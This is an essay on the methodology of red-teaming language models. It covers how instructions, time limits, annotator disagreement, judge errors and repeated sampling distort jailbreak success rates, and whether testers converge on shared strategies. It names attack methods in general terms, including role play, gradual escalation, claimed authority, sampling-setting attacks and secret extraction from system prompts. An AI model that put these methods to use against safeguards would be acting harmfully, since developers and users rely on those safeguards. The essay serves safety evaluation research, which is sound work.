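In 2024, Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on successive versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Four had a single round. Microsoft and OpenAI used early rounds to decide which risks to examine in later ones, so their later testers worked on areas that already looked weak. One of Anthropic's exercises focused on national security, but testers more often looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.

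The review ends with a set of questions for organisers, which distinguishes three possible aims: showing that a few weaknesses exist, finding a wide range of them, or assessing the risk of one in particular. An exercise that reports ten failures has easily shown that weaknesses exist. Whether it has found a wide range depends on how different the failures are, and the count is little use for assessing a particular risk without the number of attempts.

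Testers may also disagree about what their job is. In *Organization Matters*, some interviewees described red-teamers as adversaries, and another described them as security guards. A tester acting as an adversary will probably try any attack that might work, while one acting as a guard may work through a list of what the model mustn't give out. The two could test the same chatbot for the same amount of time and report very different faults.

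Readers often can't tell how an exercise worked because organisers publish little about it. Only three of the six exercises released any examples of harmful behaviour, and only one, an Anthropic exercise, released its full set of 38,961 attacks. In the longer version of their review, Feffer and colleagues note that some organisers withheld details as "too sensitive", including in tests related to national security. The review covers only what organisations made public, so some of the missing details may exist in internal documents, but outsiders can't use those to compare results.

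### Thirteen ways for instructions to differ

Two years later, Feffer and colleagues examined what organisers tell attackers to do. They collected 228 works and found that the instructions and the exercises around them vary in thirteen ways.

| What varies | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour | One field, such as medicine |
| Length | A single line | Several hundred words |
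| Examples | None | Complete attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None | Categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise required | None | A professional licence |
| System under test | A chatbot in a chat window | An agent reached through code |
| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions | Orders to ignore ethics |
| Role | One role, writing attacks | Separate attackers, judges and report writers |
| Scoring | A yes-or-no mark afterwards | A number after every attempt |
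| Form of the results | Free text | A fixed template |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | Two weeks |
| Schedule | Everyone together | Each tester alone |
| Incentive | Pay or prizes | An appeal to help make AI safer |

Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same harm but differ in almost every other way. Some design choices also directly affect the success rate. In one contest, organisers gave no points for attacks that took more than a set number of turns. Entrants had no reason to try the gradual attacks that people elsewhere found useful, so a low success rate in that contest wouldn't show that such attacks fail.

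Organisers usually give human testers limits, such as a ban on deleting data or on raising several topics in one conversation. They tend to tell an attacking model that no legal or ethical rules apply to it, partly because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse. If people do worse than the model in a head-to-head comparison, these limits may be part of the reason.

### Simulated attacks with different instructions

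To measure the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues took the instruction sheets from five real exercises with human testers. They used a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to rewrite each sheet for each of three risks: harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. Each risk was described at three levels of detail (a broad domain, a narrower type of harm and one specific example), giving 45 versions in total.

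The same model then followed each version to write 100 attacks. Sending them straight to the chatbots didn't work, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, the automated method that rewrites an attack in response to a score. They used the attacks against five chatbots, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

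| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad domain | 18.3% |
| Narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
| Specific example of harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker draw on its training and long ones provide useful context, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping enough. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

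The researchers also compared how much the risk being tested and the choice of chatbot affected the success rate. A typical change of risk multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.24, and a typical change of chatbot multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17%, which is close to the overall average, to about 20% and 21% respectively. A reader who saw only the two success rates could easily mistake a difference in the risk being tested for a difference between chatbots.

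### How far to trust the simulation

The researchers assigned the risks and levels of detail themselves. But the examples and definitions came with the original sheets, so their effects are much less certain.

| Source of the sheet | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan, an AI security firm | 159 | No | No |
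| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the five sheets had examples, and only two had definitions. The UK sheet had both, so it counts towards both the 21.7% and 15.1% averages. The gap between those averages must therefore come from the difference between Anthropic's sheet and Meta's. If every sheet produced the same number of valid attacks, those based on Anthropic's sheet succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's.

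Examples and definitions are only two of the possible reasons. Meta also told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep each message under 30 words, while Anthropic encouraged them to be creative. These instructions could account for much of the gap if the rewritten sheets kept them. The examples on Anthropic's sheet were topics to try rather than complete attacks, and KAIST's sheet was counted as having no examples even though it offered testers cards with suggested strategies. A fairer test would add examples to a sheet and leave the rest unchanged.

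The effect of detail is also hard to interpret, because more detail usually meant a different subject. The broad version of harm to autonomy was about people losing control over their decisions, but the narrower version was about copyright. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%, which produced the recovery in the overall figures. Because the experiment used only one specific example per risk, it can't show whether the added detail helped or that example was easy.

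A more basic problem is that each version of the instructions led the attacking model to write its own 100 requests. Some versions may have scored higher because they produced milder requests, which chatbots answer more readily. One rewritten sheet, for instance, suggested asking the chatbot to make a decision for a stressed user. Complying with that request is far less serious than giving instructions for making a poison, but both could count as one success. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates combine harms of varying severity.

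The instructions also explain little of the variation in results. The four properties together accounted for 6.2% of it, and adding the chatbot, the risk and the original sheet raised this to 10.1%. Low figures are common in this kind of analysis because individual yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict, but nobody could use these findings to forecast the result of a particular exercise.

The choice of chatbot can also matter much more than the risk. All five chatbots were openly available models from two families, Mistral and GLM, and their success rates were fairly similar. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model, whose name they withheld, the estimated variance between chatbots rose from 0.074 to 3.035. By the same calculation as before, a typical change of chatbot would then multiply or divide the odds by about 5.7, moving a 17% success rate to 54% or 3%. An estimate based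 on six models is crude, but for a developer comparing an open model with a well-defended commercial one, the choice of model may well matter more than the difference between the instructions.

In the results for the frontier model alone, definitions still had a clear effect, but the effects of detail and examples were only just significant. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no detectable effect. When the frontier model wrote the attacks instead, the effect of examples narrowly missed significance in one test, which could not easily separate examples from other differences between the five sheets.

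It is unclear whether people would respond to instructions in the same way. The explanation for the effect of definitions seems especially unlikely to apply to them. A formal definition may trigger an attacking model's safety training, but a paid tester won't refuse the task because the instructions define hate speech. A definition might even help the tester decide which borderline replies to pursue. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace research with human participants.

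There are good reasons to expect instructions to affect how people test. The researchers take their central idea from the framing effect in psychology, in which people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. Telling people to "be creative" can also change how they perform on open-ended tasks, though the result depends on the rest of the instructions. The short-lived $50 bounty at DEF CON in 2024, which brought in many jailbreaks, is a small practical example, but it changed testers' pay as well as their instructions, and the event had no control group. A direct test would randomly assign testers one of two instruction sheets, keep everything else the same and have annotators rate the dialogues without knowing which sheet each tester had used.

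### Testers, time and access

Crowdworkers and contest entrants usually get less time and access than experts, which affects what they find as well as how often they succeed. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowds concentrated on risks where they could succeed quickly. Crowdworkers could therefore have a high success rate in an exercise that provides almost no evidence about a harm that takes a specialist several hours to investigate.

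Whether an attack succeeds can depend solely on how much time testers have. If the Scale AI researchers had kept their 30-minute limit for the biosecurity questions, the same chatbot would have looked much safer with the same testers.

Results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the average human contestant when it couldn't try drafts first, and better when it could. Human testers would presumably benefit from trying drafts too. Experts who attack a model without its safeguards can show what it is capable of saying, but their results can't be compared with results from the version the public uses.

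Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether testers' resources realistically match those of an adversary, which gives organisers a basis for choosing a time limit. Half an hour may be more than enough to represent a teenager trying to get a chatbot to swear, but far too little to represent a criminal who can keep trying for a month. Two exercises may therefore use different time limits that are both realistic. Neither success rate would be wrong, but they would measure how well the chatbot resists different adversaries.

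### What annotators disagree about

Even identical attacks can produce different success rates if different people rate the replies. Weidinger and colleagues measured this in STAR with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

STAR's alpha of 0.50 fell to 0.47 when the researchers reduced the four-point ratings to yes or no. Suppose annotators say yes to 40% of dialogues. Two annotators who did this at random would disagree on 48% of them (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). An alpha of 0.47 corresponds to disagreement on about 25%.

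That leaves the organiser with a lot of freedom in choosing which success rate to report. In this example, both annotators say yes to about 27% of the dialogues, and at least one says yes to about 53%. An organiser who requires both votes will therefore report about half the success rate of one who accepts either, from the same attacks, replies and ratings. Using a third annotator to settle disagreements would produce a figure in between.

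Better-worded instructions could have prevented some disagreements in STAR, such as the one over stereotyped characters in fiction. Annotators also disagreed about dialogues in which the chatbot accepted a user's hateful premise without adding to it, and dialogues in which the user had first told it to adopt a prejudiced viewpoint. An organiser can decide all these cases in advance, but another might reasonably decide them the other way.

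Other disagreements reflect what people know or value, as when group members and outsiders differed over hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues kept every rating because they argue that a majority vote can hide the judgment of the people most affected. Their arbitrators usually weighed both annotators' explanations in detail instead of just picking a side.

Arbitration is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict reproducible. STAR didn't send the same disputed dialogues to several independent arbitrators, so it can't show whether they would have agreed. Weidinger and colleagues consider their annotators' level of agreement comparable with that in earlier exercises. If so, disagreement between annotators is a common problem, and a difference of a few percentage points between two exercises could come entirely from who the annotators were.

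### When two success rates measure different things

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers mostly at Microsoft Research, explains when success rates can legitimately be compared. In its opening example, 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on an old one, but the comparison is worthless, however many patients took part, because the first figure is for two years and the second for three. The paper argues that researchers often make the same mistake when they compare attacks on chatbots.

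A success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack will succeed. To define that chance, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, what the attacker may do and how they combine several attempts into one result. Two success rates are comparable if the underlying chances are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own chance well.

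One of the paper's examples is an earlier study by other researchers, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. The attack with the 89% rate changed the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. For each request, the researchers generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and judged only the one that a program picked as most promising. The other attack added specially chosen text to the request, and the researchers judged a single reply.

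The 89% is roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while the 31% is the chance of success in a single try. Even if a request succeeds only 1% of the time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success in 98% of cases. The attack that scored 89% may be better, but these figures can't show it. The paper suggests giving the other attack 392 tries too, using the many versions of the added text which that attack produces as it runs.

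The Microsoft researchers repeated part of the study to find out how much the extra tries had mattered. They used 100 harmful requests and generated 49 replies at each setting. The chance of success on a single try stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. The settings therefore helped mainly because the attacker could try again. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never worked a small chance on each try, which was often enough for at least one success in 49.

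In another test, they sent 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a highly random setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. A large study of 17 jailbreak methods, using the same requests, had reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable either. Even so, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first check that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

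The number of tries also matters in human red-teaming, but it is harder to see because an organiser may record a half-hour session full of retries as one attempt. No single number is right for every test, but readers can judge a comparison only if the organiser records how many tries each side had.

### Harmless requests and uneven judges

A success rate can also mislead if the requests aren't harmful. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the 160 requests in the large jailbreak study included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult website subscriptions work. A chatbot can answer these without breaking any reasonable rule. The Microsoft researchers judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The jailbreak study had reported a success rate above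 80% in this category and treated it as evidence that the models were breaking OpenAI's rules.

People who write their own attacks can create the same problem. A tester who needs a success before the end of a shift may settle for a request that is only slightly improper. If annotators judge only whether the chatbot complied, not whether complying was wrong, the exercise will seem to have found a serious fault. STAR reduced this risk by assigning testers a specific rule and asking annotators whether the chatbot had broken it.

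Errors by the judge cause further trouble, even if it is equally accurate for both chatbots. The reported success rate is

*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

where *s* is the true success rate, *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The paper gives an example of two chatbots with the same true success rate and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The error rates below follow from its other figures.

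| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks wrongly counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chatbot B looks much less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. Running more attacks would only make the wrong result more precise.

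One group of researchers noticed that two automated judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges may also count an attack as successful when it only makes the chatbot produce nonsense. In another study, the judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker. Human annotators would be unlikely to make that mistake, but they could easily be stricter with a chatbot whose manner they dislike.

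Organisers can correct for these errors if they know *h* and *f*. Subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing by *h* − *f* gives 50% for both chatbots in the table. To estimate *h* and *f*, people have to rate a sample of replies from each chatbot, and ideally from each method of attack. That is more work than checking the judge once on a mixed sample. The correction also assumes that the human ratings are correct, which is hard to defend for hate speech or stereotypes because annotators often disagree about them.

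### Common standards or better reporting

Official interest in red-teaming has grown faster than agreement on how to do it. The US executive order of 2023, which a new administration revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and told government agencies to develop guidelines for it. In the same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about which approaches count as red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which 98% agreed that companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But in 2024 they found no standard procedure for reporting red-teaming results, and warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

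Reporting of red-teaming instructions was still inconsistent two years later. Some of the works that Feffer and colleagues collected in 2026 included their full instructions. Others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

Using the same instructions, time limits and annotators in every exercise would make it much easier to see whether one chatbot is safer than another. Weidinger and colleagues make a modest version of this argument for STAR, whose instructions come from a template. Exercises that use similar templates have fewer uncontrolled differences than exercises that let testers do as they like.

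But organisers hire people partly because they can improvise, and a tester who has to complete an assigned task may not have time to follow up an odd reply on another subject. Fixed instructions may hinder specialists, so Weidinger and colleagues suggest using the instructions as a starting point for them. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older argument from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit". If an organisation treats it as one, people may share less about the weaknesses they know of because they want a good result.

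*Comparison requires valid measurement* allows for both kinds of work, since its requirements apply only to exercises whose success rates someone intends to compare. A tester who discovers that a voice assistant sometimes imitates its user has found a problem worth fixing, whether it happens in 1% or 20% of conversations. The developer will want a success rate later to check whether the fix worked.

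A less restrictive solution is to let organisers run exercises as they choose but require them to publish enough detail for others to interpret the results. They would have to report the instructions, the time and number of attempts, the testers' access to the chatbot and the rule for deciding what counts as a success. If publishing the instructions would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing them along the thirteen dimensions instead. A description such as "no examples, three defined categories of harm, 30 minutes" would reveal little to attackers, but readers would still know not to compare the result with that of a two-week exercise.

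Organisers should also keep a record of every attempt and rating, not just the totals. Another team could then apply its own judge to the dialogues or count successes per attempt instead of per goal. The Microsoft researchers had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. But even complete records can't show what testers would have done with different instructions or another hour.

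A developer with enough money could have testers spend part of their time on fixed tasks, with the same limits and judging rules in every round, and the rest on whatever seems promising. The fixed tasks would allow comparisons between versions of a chatbot, and the free part would leave room for unexpected findings. But the fixed tasks would need regular replacement, because a chatbot can improve faster on a familiar test than against people who are free to try something else. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted all the contestants' old attacks but not all of GPT-Red's new ones.

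## Recorded sessions and whether testers converge on the same strategies

Giving testers unstructured time is useful only if different testers try different strategies and topics. Records of red-teaming sessions contain a lot of repetition, but most can't show whether many people had the same idea or a few people kept repeating their own.

Testers can converge on a topic, a strategy or both. Suppose two testers try to get a chatbot to insult an ethnic group. One asks for a play with a bigoted character, and the other starts with mild jokes and escalates, so they share a topic but use different strategies. A third tester who asks for a play in which a doctor recommends a dangerous drug dose uses the first tester's strategy, role play, on a new topic. When testers converge on topics, some kinds of harm go untested. A chatbot can also look safe because the testers all used similar strategies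 and nobody tried one that would have worked.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made for Anthropic, about eight times as many as in the closest earlier collection. For each attack, a crowdworker wrote a short description of the plan, then exchanged a few messages with a model on a single topic. After every message, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five of these dialogues, usually on five different topics. By their own ratings, crowdworkers succeeded about 35% of the time.

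About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. A habit shared by a few of the busiest people could therefore look like a habit of the whole team. Some crowdworkers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies.

Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and "non-violent unethical behavior" such as lying and cheating. The tag "other" was also common, so the crowdworkers had ideas that the researchers' list didn't cover. Self-harm, child abuse, terrorism and human trafficking were much rarer. The most common topics weren't always the most successful. For example, attempts to get offensive language seemed to succeed less often than requests for advice on committing violence.

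The crowdworkers missed some kinds of attack entirely. The researchers saw no requests for harmful programs, even though the models had learned partly from Python code. Anthropic's staff also found that asking a model to play a malicious character worked on a version trained on people's preferences to be helpful and harmless, and they say this strategy is absent from the crowdworkers' attacks. If nearly 39,000 attempts did miss role play, which soon became one of the most familiar strategies, that is striking evidence that testers converge on the same strategies.

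The reviewers tagged only about 3% of the attacks, and they recorded topics rather than strategies, so they could have missed a few cases of role play. The crowdworkers also had little need for clever strategies, because about 70% of their attacks were on models that had either no safeguard or only example conversations showing good behaviour. A tester who can get a harmful reply by asking for it has no reason to invent a character. Attacks on a weak chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would try against a well-defended one.

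### The public event at DEF CON

In the 2023 contest at DEF CON, a much larger group of 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days. In a White House statement, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the contest the first public event of its kind. According to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, participants held 17,469 conversations containing 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation.

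The 21 challenges were laid out like the board in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The public radio station KQED reported that participants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group. Each of the three winners received a graphics processor.

According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary ways of instructing a chatbot. Participants did well when they asked a model to play a role or write a story. They could also get a model to agree with a false claim by speaking as an authority on the subject.

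The summary lists the strategies that worked but not how many people tried each one, so it isn't evidence that most participants used the same strategies. Some of the eight models also had little safety training, while others had extra filters, and the conversation records didn't identify the model's developer. A strategy might therefore rank highly because people happened to use it on the less protected models.

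Still, role play was apparently absent among Anthropic's crowdworkers but prominent at DEF CON about a year later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and people began posting their successful attacks online. Many DEF CON participants may have got ideas from the same posts, though they could also have thought of role play themselves.

### Pay and scoring

Most of Anthropic's attackers came from the online labour platform Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five dialogues. At two sets an hour, an attacker earned $15 to $19, and one who found a way to finish four would have earned $30 to $38. The people who reviewed finished dialogues were instead paid by the hour, which was intended to spare them from quotas.

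Some testers did this with a template, asking for an insulting term for X that started with Y and changing X and Y each time. Twenty choices of X and 26 letters would give 520 attacks with almost no extra thought. Counting topics might make these attacks look varied, because the target of the insult changes even though the strategy stays the same.

The researchers think attackers used templates because they were paid per task. This explanation is convincing, but they didn't test it or report how many attacks came from templates. Anthropic also paid 17 attackers $20 an hour through another platform, Upwork. Comparing how often the hourly and per-task attackers repeated themselves would be a useful first check, although 17 people is a small sample. STAR's organisers paid testers for their time, which removed the reason to rush but didn't reward variety.

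Contest scoring can have a similar effect to pay. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a secret in a chatbot's instructions and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. Attackers could practise as much as they liked, but in the scored phase they did best by extracting the most secrets in the fewest attempts. The sensible approach was to develop one attack that worked widely and adjust it for each of the 44 defences, and at least two of the three winning teams did this.

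Testers often reused openings. The first 20 characters of the first message took only 6,402 different forms across 137,063 chats, and only 30% of the full first messages were distinct. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that many teams started with a common structure and then varied it. Everyone had the same goal, so the repetition does not reflect a preference for one topic.

However, the totals don't show whether different teams used the same openings. A team that sent one message to all 44 defences would produce as much repetition as 44 teams that each sent it once. Teams could also run scripts, so software may have sent some of the repeated messages. Openings are also a crude guide to strategy, because people can word the same trick differently or begin different tricks with the same polite phrase.

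The winning defences are better evidence that different teams had the same ideas. All three included fake secrets to mislead attackers. Many participants assumed that their opponents would build defences like their own, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that they were right. But winners aren't a typical sample, and fake secrets may have been common among them because they worked, whether or not other teams tried them.

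Scoring can also encourage people to resubmit attacks that already work, as it did with the trimmed attacks in the contest Nasr and colleagues studied. A high success count in such a contest may therefore include many near-copies.

### Copying online

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for fun or out of curiosity. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Participants shared their attempts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One described a core of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who would adopt each other's ideas or "bounce ideas off each other", as in improvised theatre. Another collected other people's attacks in a blog post and took care to credit their inventors.

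Professional testers borrowed from the same public examples. A member of a company red team said the team started with an academic framework for attacking older kinds of AI, but when it moved to language models, it did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months". If several companies built their first collections of attacks this way, their tests would overlap even if they never shared results.

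Copying lets a newcomer start from an approach that works and improve it, and Inie and colleagues regard red-teaming as a team effort for this reason. Developers also keep fixing the faults that people publicise, so a copied prompt may soon stop working. People then have to change the prompt, though rewording it may be enough, without a new strategy. Participants gained recognition for posts that others found interesting, which gave them a reason to look for something new.

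The study probably makes the community seem more closely connected than it was, because the researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions and then asked each participant to suggest others. This is a good way to find experts, but it tends to recruit people who know each other and miss anyone who attacks chatbots alone. The interviews show how ideas spread, but they don't measure what share of attacks were copies.

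### Copying through datasets

Researchers also copy attacks by reusing old datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that 12 of its 22 practitioners had created their own datasets of attacks and ten had reused existing ones. Some of the ten had little choice because few datasets existed when they began. Others needed the same test prompts as earlier papers to make a fair comparison. That reason is scientifically valid, but reuse can let a gap in one dataset persist through years of research.

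Two of the practitioners who reused datasets complained about repetition. One found that BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, listed more than 100 harmful actions but mostly reworded the same sentences. The other said that many prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, differed only superficially. When recruiting participants, the researchers looked only at the first 100 search results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, partly because many later results duplicated datasets higher up the list.

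Reusing a dataset also means adopting its definition of harm. One practitioner sampled mostly requests for illegal advice and considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Others filtered their data with automated classifiers, so any prompt the classifier didn't flag as harmful was left out. Practitioners rarely questioned the categories they had inherited, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

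The format of a dataset can restrict testers' strategies as well as their topics. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked on single messages, which rules out strategies that need a conversation, such as gradual escalation. A team could collect thousands of these prompts, on every topic it can think of, without testing whether a chatbot gives in on the tenth message.

Anthropic's 2022 dataset of red-team attacks is still in circulation, and the interview study lists it as one of four major collections. The habits of about 50 prolific crowdworkers may therefore still influence what researchers look for.

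### Shared backgrounds and instructions

All 22 practitioners in the interview study had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none reported working with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming. Twenty treated red-teaming mainly as a search through possible prompts. One person building a dataset about social stigmas removed any that didn't seem reasonable to his team or to people living in the United States. In the study by Inie and colleagues, 24 of the 28 participants described themselves as men.

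None of this shows that people who think alike use similar attacks, though it is plausible. Anthropic, for instance, collected demographic information anonymously and couldn't link it to individual attacks. A proper test would compare the strategies of a mixed team with those of a uniform team of the same size.

The organisers of the DEF CON event hoped that a wider public would bring different ideas. The participants included 220 community college students as well as experienced hackers. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public exercises include more varied perspectives than the typical professional red team. The summary of results doesn't compare the strategies of students, security professionals and others, so it can't show whether the wider public did bring different ideas.

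Instructions may also steer people towards the same ideas. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and listed a few sample topics. Discrimination, hate speech and bullying were among the five most common topics that resulted. The wording may well have contributed, but many people would also think of these kinds of misbehaviour first. Feffer and colleagues' experiment on instructions measured how often simulated attacks succeeded, not how similar they were.

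Anthropic's efforts to protect its workers may have narrowed the range of attacks further. The instructions encouraged people to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material and let them avoid any subject they wanted to, which could help explain why so few attacks concerned self-harm or child abuse. It would be wrong to remove this protection for the sake of variety. A developer who needs evidence on such subjects can recruit people who have specifically agreed to work on them and give them suitable support.

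### Evidence of variety

Large collections also contain many different ideas. Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques from only 28 interviews. Anthropic's researchers mapped the attacks they had collected by meaning and found small clusters they hadn't expected, including subtle attempts to get misinformation and attacks about animal abuse. In the study of AdaTest++, the early tool for testers, participants' own topics rarely overlapped.

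These numbers are hard to interpret because researchers decide how finely to divide strategies. Inie and colleagues mention an earlier study that sorted 78 published jailbreaks into ten patterns, and another that sorted the attempts of 92 people into eight approaches, one of which was to change an existing prompt slightly. The difference between eight approaches and 35 techniques may come entirely from how the researchers drew the categories. However, Inie and colleagues stopped recruiting when further interviews added little to their categories, which suggests that this particular community had a fairly limited set of approaches.

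Contest totals can exaggerate variety. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. They succeeded 62,000 times, but the contest had only 44 target behaviours, so the successes covered at most 968 different combinations of behaviour and model. The rest must have repeated a combination already achieved. Contestants could still have used thousands of different strategies, but the number can't be determined from the published totals.

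### Repetition by automated attackers

Automated red-teaming can also converge on the same strategies, so OpenAI added a reward for variety to its 2024 method. The method varies the topics by having one model brainstorm goals, and separately encourages new strategies by rewarding another model for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

Tying the reward to a specific goal presumably stops the attacker from earning it for whichever kind of harm is easiest to produce. OpenAI reports that the method generated attacks that were both more varied and effective, but its announcement gives no figures and doesn't compare the attacks with those of human testers.

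Results from 2026 don't settle whether testers converge on the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues compared how often GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attacker, and people succeeded, but not how many strategies each used. The diversity score in the PersonaTeaming experiments counted shared words, so it can't show whether adding personas changed the strategies.

### How to measure convergence

To measure convergence, a researcher would first label the topic and strategy of every attempt separately. A language model could help do this at scale. *MapExplorer* (2024), a study of generating new text from visual maps of a dataset, used GPT-4o to summarise the strategy in each of Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues in no more than three sentences. But the summaries also had to cover the context of the conversation and explain the harm, so the same strategy used on two topics would produce quite different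 summaries. A study of convergence would do better to request only the strategy. The plans that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote before each attack could be used to check the labels.

Counting strategies isn't enough, because a team might use ten but rely on one of them most of the time. A standard way to account for this is the effective number of strategies:

effective number = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

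where each *p* is the share of attempts that use a particular strategy. If a team uses ten strategies equally, the effective number is 10. If one strategy accounts for 55% of attempts and nine others for 5% each, it falls to about 3.1.

The effective number still doesn't show whether testers repeat their own strategies or use the same ones as each other. To distinguish the two, a researcher can calculate how often two randomly chosen attempts share a strategy, both when they come from the same tester and when they come from different testers. The table compares three invented teams of ten people, each making the same large number of attempts.

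| How the team works | Two attempts by one tester match | Two attempts by different testers match | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tester uses one strategy that nobody else uses | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Everyone divides their attempts equally between the same two strategies | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Everyone divides their attempts equally among the same ten strategies | 10% | 10% | 10 |

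The first and last teams have the same effective number, but their organisers should draw different conclusions about adding testers. An extra person will probably bring a new strategy if each tester has a personal favourite, but probably won't if everyone already uses the same ten.

The share of distinct messages usually falls as a collection grows, because later messages have more earlier ones to repeat. This makes collections of different sizes hard to compare directly. In the SaTML contest, 28% of first messages were distinct among the 5,461 successful chats, compared with 31% among the 131,602 unsuccessful ones. The successful group had the lower share despite being far smaller, which suggests that teams often reused messages that had worked. A fair comparison would draw the same number of chats at random from each group.

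A comparison of people and software should give both the same goals, and whoever labels the strategies shouldn't know which side wrote an attack. Anthropic's researchers said in 2022 that they planned to compare the harms that people and software uncover, but few studies since have measured the strategies of both in the same way. OpenAI rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts, Debenedetti and colleagues counted opening characters, and Inie and colleagues sorted strategies by hand. These results don't show whether people or automated attackers are more repetitive.

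### Possible remedies

STAR's randomly assigned instructions directly address convergence on topics, but they left testers to choose their own strategies. The assigned level of adversariality only set how hard testers should push, so testers with completely different instructions could all have used role play.

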